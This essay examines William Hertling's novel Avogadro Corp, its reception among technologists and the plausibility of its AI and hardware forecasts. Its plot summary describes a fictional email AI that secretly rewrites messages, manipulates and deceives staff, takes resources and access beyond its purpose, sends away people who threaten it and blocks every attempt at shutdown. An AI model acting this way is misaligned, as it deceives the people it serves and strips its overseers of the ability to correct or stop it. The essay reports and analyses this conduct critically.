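# How Technologists Received William Hertling's Novel Avogadro Corp, and Whether Its AI Scenario Was Plausible

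## The novel and the scenario it presents as possible

*Avogadro Corp: The Singularity Is Closer Than It Appears* is a thriller that the American software developer William Hertling self-published in late 2011. In it, an email feature at a large internet company becomes a runaway artificial intelligence after its designer tampers with it to save it from cancellation. The company, Avogadro, is a thinly disguised Google that makes its money from advertising and offers search, email, maps, office software and a phone operating system. The book reviewer Mal Warwick noted that its cofounder Sean Leonov, the son of Russian immigrants, resembles Google's Sergey Brin.

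Hertling wanted readers to take the story as a forecast, writing early in 2012 that everything from the corporate setting to the technology should reinforce the idea that "this could be happening today". Some people in the technology industry, including the investor Brad Feld, recommended the book as a forecast, while other readers thought its technology implausible.

### The author and the book

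Hertling wrote as a corporate software insider. According to his own biography, he worked as a programmer and web strategist at Hewlett-Packard, where he led social media strategy and developed several web services. He still worked there after the novel came out, while he was writing his third book, according to Indies Unlimited's *Featured Author*.

His part in Tripwire, a Portland company whose software detects tampering with computer files, is less certain. In the same biography he writes that he "cofounded Tripwire with Gene Kim". The Lifeboat Foundation calls him a cofounder and Director of Engineering, and the security reviewer Scott Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, also calls him a cofounder. But Tripwire names only Kim as its founder, and TWST's executive profile *W.wyatt Starnes* (2001) credits Kim and Wyatt Starnes. Hertling once called Kim "founder of Tripwire" in a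 fundraising text that quoted Kim's praise for the novel. He may well have held an engineering post there, but the cofounder claim seems to rest on his own account and on profiles that probably draw on it.

That fundraising text, for a Kickstarter campaign he never launched, also records where the idea came from. Over lunch, Hertling argued that faster computers would inevitably lead to human-level AI. A friend objected that people would still have to write the program, and that they weren't clever enough to write something as intelligent as themselves. He challenged Hertling to describe how it could happen. Hertling answered with a plot that avoids the objection, because nobody at Avogadro sets out to build human-level AI. The staff build a narrow tool that works, and one of them then gives it a goal and far too much access.

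Hertling (2014) recalled writing the first draft, a 27,000-word novella, in December 2009 and expanding it to 67,000 words over the next two years while taking writing classes. He dates the release to November 2011, as does the trade listing in Bookwire's *Avogadro Corp*, which names Liquididea Press as the publisher. Elsewhere he dates it to December, when he announced the publication on his blog. On 21 December, a guest reviewer in Silicon Florist's *Avogadro Corp* (2011) described the book as "published this month". Most likely the ebook went on sale in November and the publicity followed. About 50,000 people had a copy by September 2014, when he issued a rewritten second edition with better prose, about 3,000 more words and the same story.

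### What ELOPe does as designed

Avogadro's programmers intend ELOPe, short for Email Language Optimization Project, as an addition to AvoMail, the company's email service. It suggests wording, chosen for the particular recipient, that makes that person more likely to do what the sender wants.

John Walker, the programmer who ran the website Fourmilab, gave a clear account of the design in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014). All AvoMail traffic passes through Avogadro's machines, so ELOPe can examine how a recipient has responded to other correspondents and fit its suggestions to that record. Walker compared the method to the statistical analysis of text behind Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

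In an invented example, an employee writes to a manager asking for three more servers. ELOPe searches the manager's old mail for similar requests and finds that those mentioning revenue tended to succeed, while those mentioning deadlines tended to fail. It then offers the employee a sentence about revenue. To do this, it has to recognise the request in a message, generate natural English, and work out from past correspondence which wording led to the result the sender wanted. This last task, called outcome analysis, separates ELOPe from a writing aid because the program must connect the words of an email with something a person did afterwards.

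In the novel's pilot test, the suggestions work uncannily well, even on members of the ELOPe team who know that the program has altered the text they are reading. This becomes important later because, if knowing about the manipulation gives so little protection, a suspicious employee is not much safer than a trusting one.

### From a server shortage to a runaway program

David Ryan, who leads the project with his chief architect Mike Williams, impresses Avogadro's executives with the results but does not tell them that ELOPe needs thousands of times more servers than any other project. Even the small in-house test uses some of the reserve capacity that keeps AvoMail running, and the executive responsible for that capacity loses patience. In Howitt's summary, this executive is Gary Mitchell, vice-president of Communication Products. In Hertling's early synopsis, it is a vice-president of Operations,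 and David and Mike have two weeks to reduce the load or ELOPe will be removed from the servers, which would end the project.

They fail to make the program faster. A few days before the deadline, David stays up late and gives ELOPe access to the company's internal email. He has it secretly rewrite any message that mentions ELOPe, and embeds a directive to maximise the project's success. As Fourmilab reconstructs his reasoning, the real obstacle is persuading the people who control the servers, and ELOPe is designed to persuade.

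This change is central to the plot, and it affects more than the program's reach. ELOPe was designed to show its suggestions to the sender, who could refuse them, and to serve whatever purpose the sender had. After David's night of work, it alters messages without telling anyone and serves one fixed purpose no matter who is writing.

At first the change does what he hoped. Other divisions give up 5,000 servers to the project, and specialists in high-performance computing come to improve the code. Innocuous-looking emails persuade staff to grant more resources and build new capabilities. Developers connect ELOPe to more of the company's systems, and according to Howitt, it begins to read private chats and social media feeds and listen to phone calls. More information about people makes its messages more persuasive, which in turn brings it more machines and more information.

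People who look closely at the project then lose access to their accounts or receive orders that send them elsewhere. Mike goes to Wisconsin on a false errand and is out of reach when David needs him. In her review for the *Portland Book Review*, Barbara Cothern mentions "even murder" among the steps the program takes to prevent its shutdown. For no obvious reason, the company orders major upgrades to its data centres on offshore barges, where robots guard the hardware. Hertling writes on his web page for the book that the program also redirects corporate funds and reassigns personnel. ELOPe forges press releases that influence other firms and whole countries.

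Gene Keyes, an elderly auditor who distrusts computers, pieces it together. He keeps his records on paper, so ELOPe, which can rewrite any email, cannot alter them. Working in an empty building through the two-week holiday shutdown, he finds one financial discrepancy after another. By the time Gene, David and Mike act together, the program anticipates and blocks each attempt to turn it off. Mike also notices in the news that ELOPe seems to be encouraging peace agreements and steadying financial markets, so the three are unsure whether they should stop it at all.

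### What a reader has to accept

Four separate claims hold this story up, and a reader can grant some of them while rejecting others.

One is that software can learn to persuade individuals, which takes more than fluent writing. ELOPe's advantage comes from knowing that a given phrase works on one person and fails on another. Everything later in the plot depends on this ability, since the program has no other power at first.

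The plot also depends on a company acting on email alone. Hertling gave an example in *The Last Firewall Minus Four Paragraphs*, a page of his blog posts from 2013. When a manager is about to go on holiday, ELOPe writes to a colleague in the manager's name, explaining a decision and asking the colleague to handle questions about it. Everyone else receives an announcement of the decision that names the colleague as the contact. The colleague is real and believes the message, so anyone who checks gets a sincere confirmation. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over money or access rather than breaking into a machine. Howitt wrote that most security professionals had already seen every such technique in the novel. That is good evidence that a single deception could work, but weaker evidence that a company would move thousands of servers,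 hire specialists and refit its barges before anyone with authority asked a question face to face. A holiday shutdown would, however, give people fewer chances to ask.

The scenario also requires a program told to advance a project to begin protecting itself. Hertling makes this step easy to believe in one respect. David wrote the directive specifically to prevent a shutdown, and the project fails if its software is taken off the servers, so keeping the software running is part of what he told ELOPe to do. ELOPe therefore does not need to fear death, and the story does not depend on the much broader idea that a machine with any goal would resist being turned off.

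It is harder to believe that ELOPe could do it. The program David built improves sentences that somebody else has written. To send Mike to Wisconsin, it must identify him as a threat, invent a pretext, write the messages from scratch and foresee that his absence will matter. Skill at wording does not give a program the ability to plan like this, and 5,000 more servers would not obviously do so either. This is the biggest gap in the scenario, and the novel mostly leaves it unexplained. Reviewers did not criticize the novel for this. Cothern thought the program's evolution "seems logical", and Howitt most enjoyed that Hertling did not go into the workings of ELOPe's self-awareness and concentrated on how little effort it takes to fool people. That is a sensible storytelling choice, but it means the vividness of the office deceptions is no evidence that a program could plan them.

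The remaining claim, that the physical equipment exists, is the easiest to check and the least necessary to the plot. Floating data centres and armed robots make ELOPe harder to switch off. Without them the ending would change, but ELOPe would still gain its power in the same way. In 2013 Hertling defended most of the hardware as real or under research, but conceded that he had made up the language optimisation.

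None of these claims requires ELOPe to be conscious. Walker raised the question in his Fourmilab review and declined to answer it: "Who knows? Is Watson conscious?" Almost everybody would say that Watson is not, he wrote, yet it is a formidable *Jeopardy!* contestant. Howitt and Cothern read the book differently. Howitt calls ELOPe sentient, and Cothern describes software that thinks on its own. Walker's reading fits the plot better, because every event in it requires a program that pursues its goal effectively, whether or not that program has experiences. The series is more definite about ELOPe's intelligence. Reviewing the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, in Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William*, Walker reported that ELOPe had made the leap to strong AI, another name for human-level AI, and had become a largely benign influence after a rough start.

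### The date and the subtitle

Hertling left the year out of the novel but disclosed in 2013 that the story takes place in 2015 and that the next two books follow at ten-year intervals. The events are therefore set only four years after publication and six after the first draft, which makes the book unusually easy to compare with what followed. Google launched Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails, in November 2015.

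The subtitle makes a bolder claim than the date does. The "Singularity" is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes very hard to predict. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. In Kurzweil's version, as Walker summarised it in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, computers exceed the human brain and start to design their own successors. Progress then reaches the physical limits of computation almost instantly by human standards. Kurzweil expected this in 2045. Hertling's subtitle plays on Kurzweil's title and on the warning on American car mirrors that objects are closer than they appear.

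The plot does not quite amount to a forecast that the singularity is thirty years closer. ELOPe acquires machines and gets human programmers to improve it, but it does not design a successor. In Hertling's 2015, the first human-level AI arrives and hardly anyone knows it exists. In the sequel, set ten years later, its existence is still a secret, and ordinary politics has survived well enough for Avogadro's chief executive to become president of the United States.

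## Brad Feld and the other technologists who recommended the book

The novel's most persistent champion was Brad Feld, a managing director of the venture capital firm Foundry Group and a cofounder of Techstars, which runs training programmes for start-ups. He recommended Hertling's work for years, starting in 2012, and thought the book useful for anyone wanting to prepare for the future. Several other technologists liked it for the narrower reason that they recognised the company.

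### From an investors' meeting to a conference stage

In February 2012, Feld gave a talk called "Resistance Is Futile" in Park City, Utah, at the annual meeting of an investor in his firm's funds. He had given versions of it since the previous autumn, using the same slides but improvising the words. At a slide titled "Science Fiction Is Becoming Science Fact", he usually talked about John Underkoffler, who imagined the technology in the film *Minority Report* and then cofounded the company Oblong around it. This time he also talked about *Avogadro Corp*, which he had just read after several friends recommended it.

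Feld described the talk the next day in a blog post, *Book: Avogadro Corp*. He called the novel "tremendous" and likened it to Daniel Suarez's thrillers *Daemon* and *Freedom™*. He wrote that it was science fiction with a "five year aperture", apparently meaning that it looks about five years ahead. In his view, it described in solid technical detail issues that people were already dealing with and that would affect them "by 2015, if not sooner". He was about to attend a conference on internet law run by Silicon Flatirons, a centre at the University of Colorado Law School, and thought everyone there should read all three novels.

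Feld's claim was vague. He did not name the issues he had in mind, discuss how ELOPe works, or predict that an email program would take over a company by 2015. The rest of the post is about how fast software and the internet were changing society. His date matches the year in which the story is set, but Hertling had not yet disclosed that year, so the match may well be a coincidence.

On 22 June 2012, Feld published a guest post in which Hertling explained how he forecast inventions from trends in computer hardware. Two days later, he reviewed the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse*. Feld described Suarez and Hertling as "geniuses" at what he called "near-term science fiction", and said their books were required reading for entrepreneurs and innovators in computing. Hertling was camping that week and returned to find that dozens of sites had republished his article and that people had tweeted about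 it almost two hundred times. One commenter on his blog wrote that "Brad" had mentioned the book a couple of times, which finally led them to buy both novels.

Feld defined "near-term" differently at different times. In a post praising Ramez Naam's novel *Nexus*, he defined it as two to ten years away. Naam had set *Nexus* more than twenty years ahead, but Feld included it because he expected its technology within a decade. In June 2013, reviewing Hertling's third novel, *The Last Firewall*, Feld defined "near-term" as within twenty years. The label therefore gives little idea of when he expected anything like ELOPe.

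Feld and Hertling appeared together in March 2014, when Silicon Flatirons devoted its annual entrepreneurship conference to science fiction. The conference's subtitle, "Is Resistance Futile?", echoed Feld's talk. The programme lists a fireside chat between the two men, followed by a panel that also included a marketing executive and an English instructor. Hertling called the chat "insanely fun" and wrote that they had discussed the inspiration for *Avogadro Corp*, their influences and investing.

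One of the organisers, the law professor Brad Bernthal, was halfway through the novel when he gave an interview for Xconomy's *What Entrepreneurs Can Learn from Sci-Fi* (2014). He said that people who know artificial intelligence respect Hertling's thoughts on the singularity, but he named none of them. His comment shows that the book had reached the people Feld wanted to reach, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

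### Why Feld read such books

Feld gave his reason in his review of *A.I. Apocalypse*. He believed the machines had already taken over and were waiting for people to catch up. He expected many crises over the next thirty years where people and machines meet. He was optimistic about how they would turn out, but thought the only way to be prepared was "to understand many different scenarios".

A novel can serve this purpose without being right, as long as it shows readers a possibility they would otherwise have missed. *Avogadro Corp* does this well because its disaster begins with an ordinary office problem and a shortcut nobody had thought to guard against. In a later post about drones, Feld wrote that most of his friends imagined 2030 by extending the present in a straight line, while a few, mostly novelists such as Hertling, could imagine sudden breaks. He also thought that failing to foresee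 unintended consequences was more likely to cause serious trouble than the killer AI that "smart people scarily predict".

By December 2014, Feld had read Hertling's fourth novel, *The Turing Exception*, alongside Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* from 1950, and noted that much of what Asimov predicted had not come true. He concluded that people have no idea where things are heading, and that nobody would know how accurate Hertling had been until 2045.

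That is a sensible case for reading the novel, and Feld could make it without taking a position on whether ELOPe could exist. But he sometimes went further. "By 2015, if not sooner" is a vague forecast, and in June 2013 he told readers that these were the books to read "if you want to understand the future". People who saw his recommendation only in short quotations would mostly have seen the forecast. When Hertling reported the 2012 review on his blog, he quoted the passage about geniuses and required reading but left out the one about scenarios.

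### How the blog post became a blurb

The endorsement on Hertling's page for the novel reworks Feld's February post in stronger terms. In the post, Feld recommended three novels to the people at one conference, where he expected to find "huge disconnects" between government, lawyers, established companies and innovators. The blurb calls the novel a book that "every single person needs to read". Feld had also guessed that very few of those attending had read the three novels, which the blurb turns into a general complaint that not enough people have.

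Other changes tie Feld's remarks more closely to the plot. "Science Fiction Is Becoming Science Fact" was the title of a slide, and he added the novel as an example while speaking. In the blurb, Hertling's book "shows" that this is happening. Feld had ended by joking that people's ignorance of these novels was a problem for them but not for the machines. The blurb changes "machines" to "[emergent] machines", which makes the joke about programs like ELOPe rather than machines in general.

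The blurb omits the phrase about a five-year aperture but keeps the words about 2015 almost unchanged. Without the rest of the post, those words read much more like a prediction that the novel's events could happen by then. Feld may have approved the new wording, since he stayed on good terms with Hertling and endorsed his later books. The post is still better evidence of what he thought when he first read the novel.

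### The grounds other technologists gave

Gene Kim of Tripwire, who also wrote *The Phoenix Project*, a novel about corporate IT, was struck by how "something as innocuous as email can subvert an entire organization". This is a judgement about organisations, and Kim could have made it even if he doubted that such software was close. In his guest post on Feld's blog, Hertling gave 2024 as the earliest date for human-level AI and added that Kim would laugh at this, which suggests Hertling thought Kim did doubt it.

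John Walker made the same argument more fully in his review for Fourmilab. He thought the novel got the feel of working in a high-tech company "just right". Many authors had written about an AI taking over society, but he found it "beyond clever" to have this happen purely through an email service. The book reminded him of the Kelvin R. Throop stories in the science fiction magazine *Analog*, which he thought also illustrated the power of words within a large organisation.

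Walker had a good point, because staff in a big company act every day on written requests from people they have never met, and a program that controlled those requests would control a good deal of the company. But when he said Hertling made the takeover "seem plausible", he was praising the storytelling. Some Goodreads reviewers thought the organisation was the weak spot. One complained that the plot works only if chief executives and world leaders never talk face to face or by phone. Another, who had spent many years in high tech, found everything believable except the speed of procurement.

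Scott Howitt recognised the novel's social engineering attacks from security work, and wrote in his 2019 review that anyone who has dealt with technologists would know the cast. He was less careful about AI, stating that many of the novel's predictions were "already reality" without listing them. The achievements he mentioned were Watson's win on *Jeopardy!*, the victory of Google's DeepMind over the Go champion Fan Hui, and Duplex, a Google system that books restaurant tables by phone. None of these systems manipulated its own company, as ELOPe does in the novel. Watson had also won in February 2011, months before the novel came out.

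Howitt wrote for the Cybersecurity Canon, a project of the security company Palo Alto Networks that picks outstanding security books for a Hall of Fame. He called the novel excellent and a must-read for people interested in how AI is applied, but he did not recommend it for the Hall of Fame or say why. Perhaps security professionals would learn little from even a well-told story about attacks they already know.

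A few endorsers commented on the technology. Ramez Naam called the book "very, very real" and argued that, since self-driving cars and AI stock-traders were becoming real, Hertling's singularity "may be just around the corner". General progress in AI gives only limited support for the novel's scenario, because engineers build a self-driving car to drive, whereas ELOPe has to gain abilities that nobody set out to give it. Nathaniel Rutman, a senior systems architect whose endorsement appears in a listing on AbeBooks, came closer to a technical claim. He thought Hertling had shown how an AI could emerge "piece by piece, from technology available today". He did not name the pieces in his short blurb, so his claim is hard to test.

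Others liked that the AI arises by accident. Jason Glaspey, who had founded several web businesses in Portland, was fascinated that "simple and benign advancements" could lead to the first AI. Wayland (2012), reviewing the first two novels together, also stressed that nobody in them intends to create an AI.

The endorsement credited to the technology magazine *Wired*, the best-known source, is the least informative. Hertling's page quotes it as "Chilling and compelling", without a reviewer, date or context. Those three words don't show whether the reviewer believed in the technology or just enjoyed the thriller.

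### Friends, early readers and a free Kindle

Some of this praise came from people close to Hertling. Kim was a good friend of his from the graduate computer science programme at the University of Arizona. Glaspey approached Hertling in December 2011 to say he would review the book on Silicon Florist, a Portland technology blog. Hertling's page quotes Glaspey and Silicon Florist separately, but if Glaspey wrote the guest review that the blog published later that month, both quotations are his.

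In February 2012, Feld wrote that friends had recommended *Avogadro Corp*, and he mentioned no connection with Hertling. That post is the best evidence that a prominent technologist came to the novel as an outsider and loved it. By 2013 he was reading Hertling's drafts. Hertling recalled reworking a sentence in *The Last Firewall* because either Feld or Harper Reed, who had been chief technology officer of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, was confused about what vehicles existed in the story. Feld appears in that novel as a minor character, and in a 2014 post he called Hertling a friend. There is no reason to doubt the sincerity of his later praise, since he had been just as enthusiastic at the start, but it adds little independent evidence to the first post.

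In December 2011 Hertling also offered a Kindle Fire, Amazon's tablet computer, to whoever best promoted the novel within a week, with gift cards for the runners-up. Sharing it on Facebook, retweeting and writing a review all counted. Glaspey wanted the contest to stay open until his review appeared, but Hertling thought an extension would be unfair to those who had already helped. He held a second round instead and gave away another tablet, this time asking people not to spam anyone.

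He reported at the time that the novel was averaging five stars on Amazon. That average is weak evidence of how readers received it, because the book was only weeks old and a prize was on offer.

### Prose, prizes and ratings

On Goodreads, which has a broader group of readers, 6,330 people had rated the novel by February 2026, giving it an average of about 3.8 out of 5. Two-thirds gave it four or five stars, and about 9 per cent gave it one or two.

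Readers who disliked the book often complained about the writing. One called the dialogue painful, and another found the prose technically sound but flat. In 2018 a reader described the novel as "Dan Brown but with computer nerds" and thought its heroes might as well be one man. This reader searched the ebook and found that the word "coffee" appears more often than the name of David's wife, the most prominent woman in the story. The same reader admitted to never being bored. Howitt had praised the same characters as recognisable. Both may be right, because a character can be a familiar office type and still be thin.

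Hertling accepted part of the criticism. The first edition had been copyedited once, and he wrote that he decided on a second round after he saw Amazon reviewers still complaining about typos and grammar. For *The Last Firewall* he used a developmental editor, a copyeditor and two rounds of proofreading.

The novel still won prizes. Hertling's *My Books* lists it as Foreword Reviews' science fiction book of the year for 2011 and as the science fiction winner at the DIY Book Festival. The Foreword Reviews gold award came in the same week of June 2012 as Feld's second review. Foreword Reviews covers books from independent publishers, so *Avogadro Corp* was not competing with all science fiction. Neither prize shows whether the technology was realistic.

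The book also sold well for a self-published first novel. Hertling reported that it had once reached second place on a list of technothrillers, with *A.I. Apocalypse* in fifth. A writer on Product Hunt, a site where people recommend new products, called it a "breakout hit" with years of "cult status in Silicon Valley". The writer gave no figures, and the only other recommendation on the page is Feld's 2012 post, which he pasted in. The known enthusiasts were not especially concentrated in Silicon Valley. Feld and Bernthal were in Colorado, and Glaspey was in Portland.

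## Hertling's case that the technology was near, and the objections

Most of the novel's admirers said its office politics were realistic. Hertling himself defended the technology in a 2013 blog post. He admitted there that readers "either love it or believe it's utterly implausible". His standard was that anything he wrote about should exist as a product, be under active research, or follow from current trends. He made a good case for the equipment and a weaker one for the intelligence that controls it.

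### The parts he called real

Hertling listed eight things from the novel and labelled six "Real", one "Research" and one "Made Up". The made-up one is language optimisation, and he quoted the technologist Jacob Perkins on how hard it would be to build.

The most solid entry is the underground data centre, Pionen, a former nuclear bunker nearly a hundred feet below ground in Sweden. The company Bahnhof runs it with fifteen full-time staff and uses submarine engines for backup power. The Netflix Prize was also real. Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever improved its film recommendations by 10 per cent, and Hertling entered. He wrote that the contest led him to apply the same kind of software to customer-support pages, and that this made them 25 per cent more helpful.

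An email-to-web bridge lets people use websites by email, so a program confined to email could reach the web through one. Hertling had read an IBM paper about such a bridge but could no longer find it. He pointed instead to www4mail, a service that seemed to have been running since 1998.

Hertling based the robots that guard Avogadro's barges on existing machines, though calling them "real" is generous. He modelled the deck robots on the Foster-Miller Talon, an armed machine that moves on tracks like a small tank. For the underwater patrols he named the Gavia, which takes interchangeable payloads, but he conceded that it was unclear whether a payload could be a weapon.

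Hertling was more careful about the barges, which he labelled "Research". Google had applied for a patent on a floating data centre in 2007, and he noted that companies often patent things they have no plans to build. He also mentioned piracy, a worry that *Google's Water Based Data Centers* (Schuler, 2008) had raised along with storms. According to EE Power's *Google Planning Wave-Powered Floating Data Center*, the barges would sit three to seven miles offshore, and the approach could power 40-megawatt data centres. The design used wave machines made by the Scottish company Pelamis, the same machines Hertling cited as the real counterpart of his "Portland Wave Converter", so two of his eight entries relate to the same patent application.

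### What became of the barges and the wave machines

Google put barges on the water in 2013, and people wondered whether they were the data centres described in the patent. Google intended them as showrooms, and Fortune reported in August 2014 that parts of one were going for scrap.

Other companies put data centres at sea much later. Kshetri (2026), in *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, describes a sealed data centre with 864 servers that Microsoft placed on the seabed off Orkney in 2018. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A small data centre on a floating platform opened near Yokohama in 2025, and the company Keppel is building a four-storey one in Singapore that it plans to open in 2028.

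The closest match to the novel is Panthalassa, which TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) describes as based in Portland, Oregon, where the novel is set. In May 2026 the company raised $140 million for steel vessels that drift in the Pacific and run AI on wave power. Its test vessel had reached its last stop before going to sea in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. That vessel will generate about 30 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the figure for Google's design. Hertling was right that the idea was feasible, but in 2015 nobody had a fleet of data center barges for a program to take over.

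The wave machines did worse. Pelamis had built a working machine by 2004. Hertling cited its 2008 wave farm off Portugal as a sign that the technology was on the market, but the farm had shut down two months after it opened, more than four years before his post. Tethys' *Pelamis Wave Power P2 Demonstration at EMEC* records that the company went into administration in November 2014, found no buyer and stopped trading. Offshore Energy's *HIE Acquires Pelamis' Intellectual Property and Assets* (2015) reported that a Scottish development agency then bought its intellectual property and some equipment. By the year the novel is set, Avogadro could not have ordered a new machine from Pelamis.

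None of this matters much to the plot, which does not depend on the barges. A bunker in Sweden and an armed robot show that a company could own such things, but not that an email program could learn to acquire them. The list also omits ELOPe's ability to plan.

### Whether a company would act on email

Hertling labelled decision-making by email "Real" based on his own job, presumably at Hewlett-Packard. From 2003 to 2011, everyone he worked with was in a different location and a different part of the organisation. They emailed every day and spoke by phone once a week. When a manager announced a decision by email, people might discuss it at a later meeting, but they had to work within it until then.

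Some Google employees who had read the novel objected that their company was very different, because its staff were centrally located and did much more in face-to-face meetings. Hertling reported this objection alongside his own experience and did not try to answer it.

Both accounts are believable, and together they suggest that Hertling combined the habits of one company with the offices of another. That makes the large favours ELOPe needs harder to hide. Even in Hertling's remote job, the weekly phone call limited how long a false decision could go unnoticed, and in his example of the forged holiday message, the manager eventually comes back.

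The objection is weaker for small requests. Companies don't hold a meeting about every server change or contractor's invoice, and a program could accomplish a good deal through such requests over time.

### Forecasting from hardware

The list concerns what existed in 2013. To argue that human-level AI was also close, Hertling relied on a forecasting method he had used since the 1990s. In *How to Predict the Future*, a repost of the article that Feld had hosted in June 2012, Hertling (2013) advised readers to ask when ordinary hardware would be powerful enough for the invention they had in mind, instead of trying to predict advances in software.

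The method starts with some measure of hardware at two dates. From these he worked out the average yearly growth and projected it forward:

future level = present level × (annual growth)^years

Hertling compared an Intel processor from 1996, which ran 541 million instructions per second, with one from 2011, which ran 177,730 million. That is a 328.5-fold increase in fifteen years, or 47 per cent a year compounded. At that rate, a processor in 2025 would run about 40 trillion instructions per second.

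The forecaster then has to decide how much hardware the invention needs. Hertling's best example is internet video. He and Gene Kim studied it as graduate students, when people kept telling him that next year would be the year for video. He assumed that the poorest acceptable picture was 320 by 200 pixels, shown 16 times a second, with one byte for each pixel. That comes to 1,024,000 bytes, or about 8.2 megabits, per second. He assumed compression could cut this to a fifth, or about 1.6 megabits. On his trend for connection speeds, home users would have connections that fast by 2005. He remembers Kim laughing at the prediction, but YouTube arrived in February of that year.

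A bad guess about how much hardware is needed changes the method's predicted date only a little. Hertling's figures imply that connection speeds grew by nearly half each year, so if compression had worked only half as well as he assumed, his date would have slipped by less than two years. But this helps only when hardware is the main obstacle, as it was for video in the 1990s. Engineers already knew how to send video over a network and were waiting for faster connections.

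The computing power needed for human-level AI is much harder to guess. In a post from early 2012, Hertling used estimates of what it would take to simulate a brain. The lowest, from Ray Kurzweil, scales up from the part of the brain that processes images. Another of Kurzweil's multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ instructions per second each to get 10¹⁵ instructions per second. Hertling raised this tenfold to get a figure nearer the middle of his range. His own worst case assumes simulating every connection between neurons and comes to 10¹⁸ instructions per second. He then worked out when different numbers of computers would reach each level.

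| Computers available | Easy (10¹⁴ instructions per second) | Middle (10¹⁶) | Difficult (10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | "now" (early 2012) | 2016 | 2028 |
| 100 | 2016 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 1 | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |

Successive dates are twelve years apart because computing power growing at 47 per cent a year takes about that long to increase a hundredfold. The novel fits near the top of the middle column because its company has thousands of servers in 2015. In the article on Feld's blog, Hertling narrowed the overall range to between 2024 and 2050.

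### How the forecasts turned out

Hertling's past predictions look accurate at first. He says that, besides YouTube, he predicted a music downloading service for 1999 or 2000, and Napster appeared in June 1999. He also calculated from the modems he owned in 1986 and 1998 that he would have a 25-megabit-per-second connection in 2012, and he had 30.

But he described these successes only after the events, and his dates for the forecasts conflict. In the article for Feld, he places the spreadsheet in the mid-1990s and the video forecast nine years before YouTube, but in the early 2012 post he dates the spreadsheet to 1998. If 1998 is right, he was only a year or so ahead of Napster, though forecasting video seven years before YouTube is still impressive.

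One of Hertling's published forecasts has clearly failed. He plotted the capacities of hard drives and flash drives, found that flash would overtake in 2016, and expected the last magnetic hard drive to be made that year. Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba all kept making hard drives long afterwards. A technology can fall behind in capacity and still be the cheapest way to store large amounts of data, as hard drives were. His method is better for estimating when a new product will become possible than when people will stop buying an old one.

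Hertling also made a mistake in another forecast, that by 2030 a computer would be small enough to implant in the brain, which he took to mean a cube a quarter of an inch on each side. He compared the size of a 1986 Apple computer with that of his 2012 phone and calculated that, at the same rate of shrinkage, a computer would take up 0.12 cubic inches in 2030. But a cube of that volume is almost half an inch on each side. His figures put the quarter-inch cube at about 2039. He did warn that the method was poorly suited to this case, because an earlier test of the trend had predicted a phone one-sixth the size of the one he owned.

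Hertling's forecast of human-level AI between 2024 and 2050 is unresolved, but it has held up well so far. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The group shortened its timelines sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, when its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That is a stricter test than matching ordinary human intelligence. If that happens, Hertling's earliest date will have been only a few years too soon.

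Hertling deserves some credit for taking the early dates seriously, but limited credit for precision, because his range spanned 26 years. He recalled a panel discussion at which the other panellists and most of the audience thought human-level AI was fifty years away, which would have meant the 2060s. He thought this view was dangerous because people do not prepare for something so distant.

Hertling was less accurate about who would build AI. He expected it to "really take off" in about 2025, when a personal computer would match Watson, which had run on three million dollars' worth of hardware with 2,880 processor cores. He thought hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts would then work on an open version of it. Many enthusiasts do work on AI, but companies with enormous data centres built the leading systems. This is closer to the novel, in which the first human-level AI appears inside a company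 with more servers than almost anyone else.

### Is computing power enough?

Hertling faced the main objection to his method in March 2012 at South by Southwest, the technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. He was on a panel called "Wall-E or Terminator" with the novelist Daniel H. Wilson, who had a background in robotics, and Chris Robson, the founder of a data analysis firm. As Hertling tells it, a co-panellist objected that human-level AI required more than faster computers, because researchers also had to solve very difficult problems, each of which took effort from very talented people.

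He did not name the co-panellist, but it was probably Wilson. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Be afraid* (2012), Wilson argued on the panel that Watson came from many separate research efforts, not from a magical breakthrough. He thought this step-by-step progress would leave people time to deal with surprises. Robson is a less likely source for the objection because he was even more alarmed about smart machines than Hertling was.

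Hertling agreed that the problems were hard but replied that the world has plenty of talented people and that cheap hardware lets them all take part. Hobbyists had built a $500 autopilot for small aircraft, while the research laboratories' version had cost $20,000. More than 100,000 people had signed up for a free Stanford course on AI. In the Netflix Prize, outside contestants had quickly overtaken the company's own software. He argued that an invention becomes possible once the hardware is good enough and inevitable once that hardware is everywhere.

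The reply makes a reasonable point about effort, but it doesn't show that effort would produce human-level AI by any particular date. Netflix contestants had a score to improve and could see at once whether an idea had worked. The autopilot hobbyists were making cheaper versions of existing technology. In 2012, nobody had a working human-level AI to copy or an agreed way to measure how far off one was.

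Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later stated the problem in general terms in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, while criticising an older forecast of human-level AI by 2010. He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing power exists, how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition improves, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. A forecaster can graph the growth of computing power, but ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

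Hertling's table and growth rate put 10,000 computers at the "easy" level by about 2004, but no human-level AI had appeared by 2012. Hertling concluded that the brain must be harder to simulate than the lowest estimate. His co-panellist could just as well have concluded that the computers were fast enough but nobody knew what to run on them. The table cannot show which conclusion is right, because either would explain why no human-level AI had appeared.

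Even so, the objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2012. It is still a good reason to distrust an exact date, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to assume the technology is far off. The forecasts of late 2026 are much closer to Hertling's range than to the fifty years he heard from the audience.

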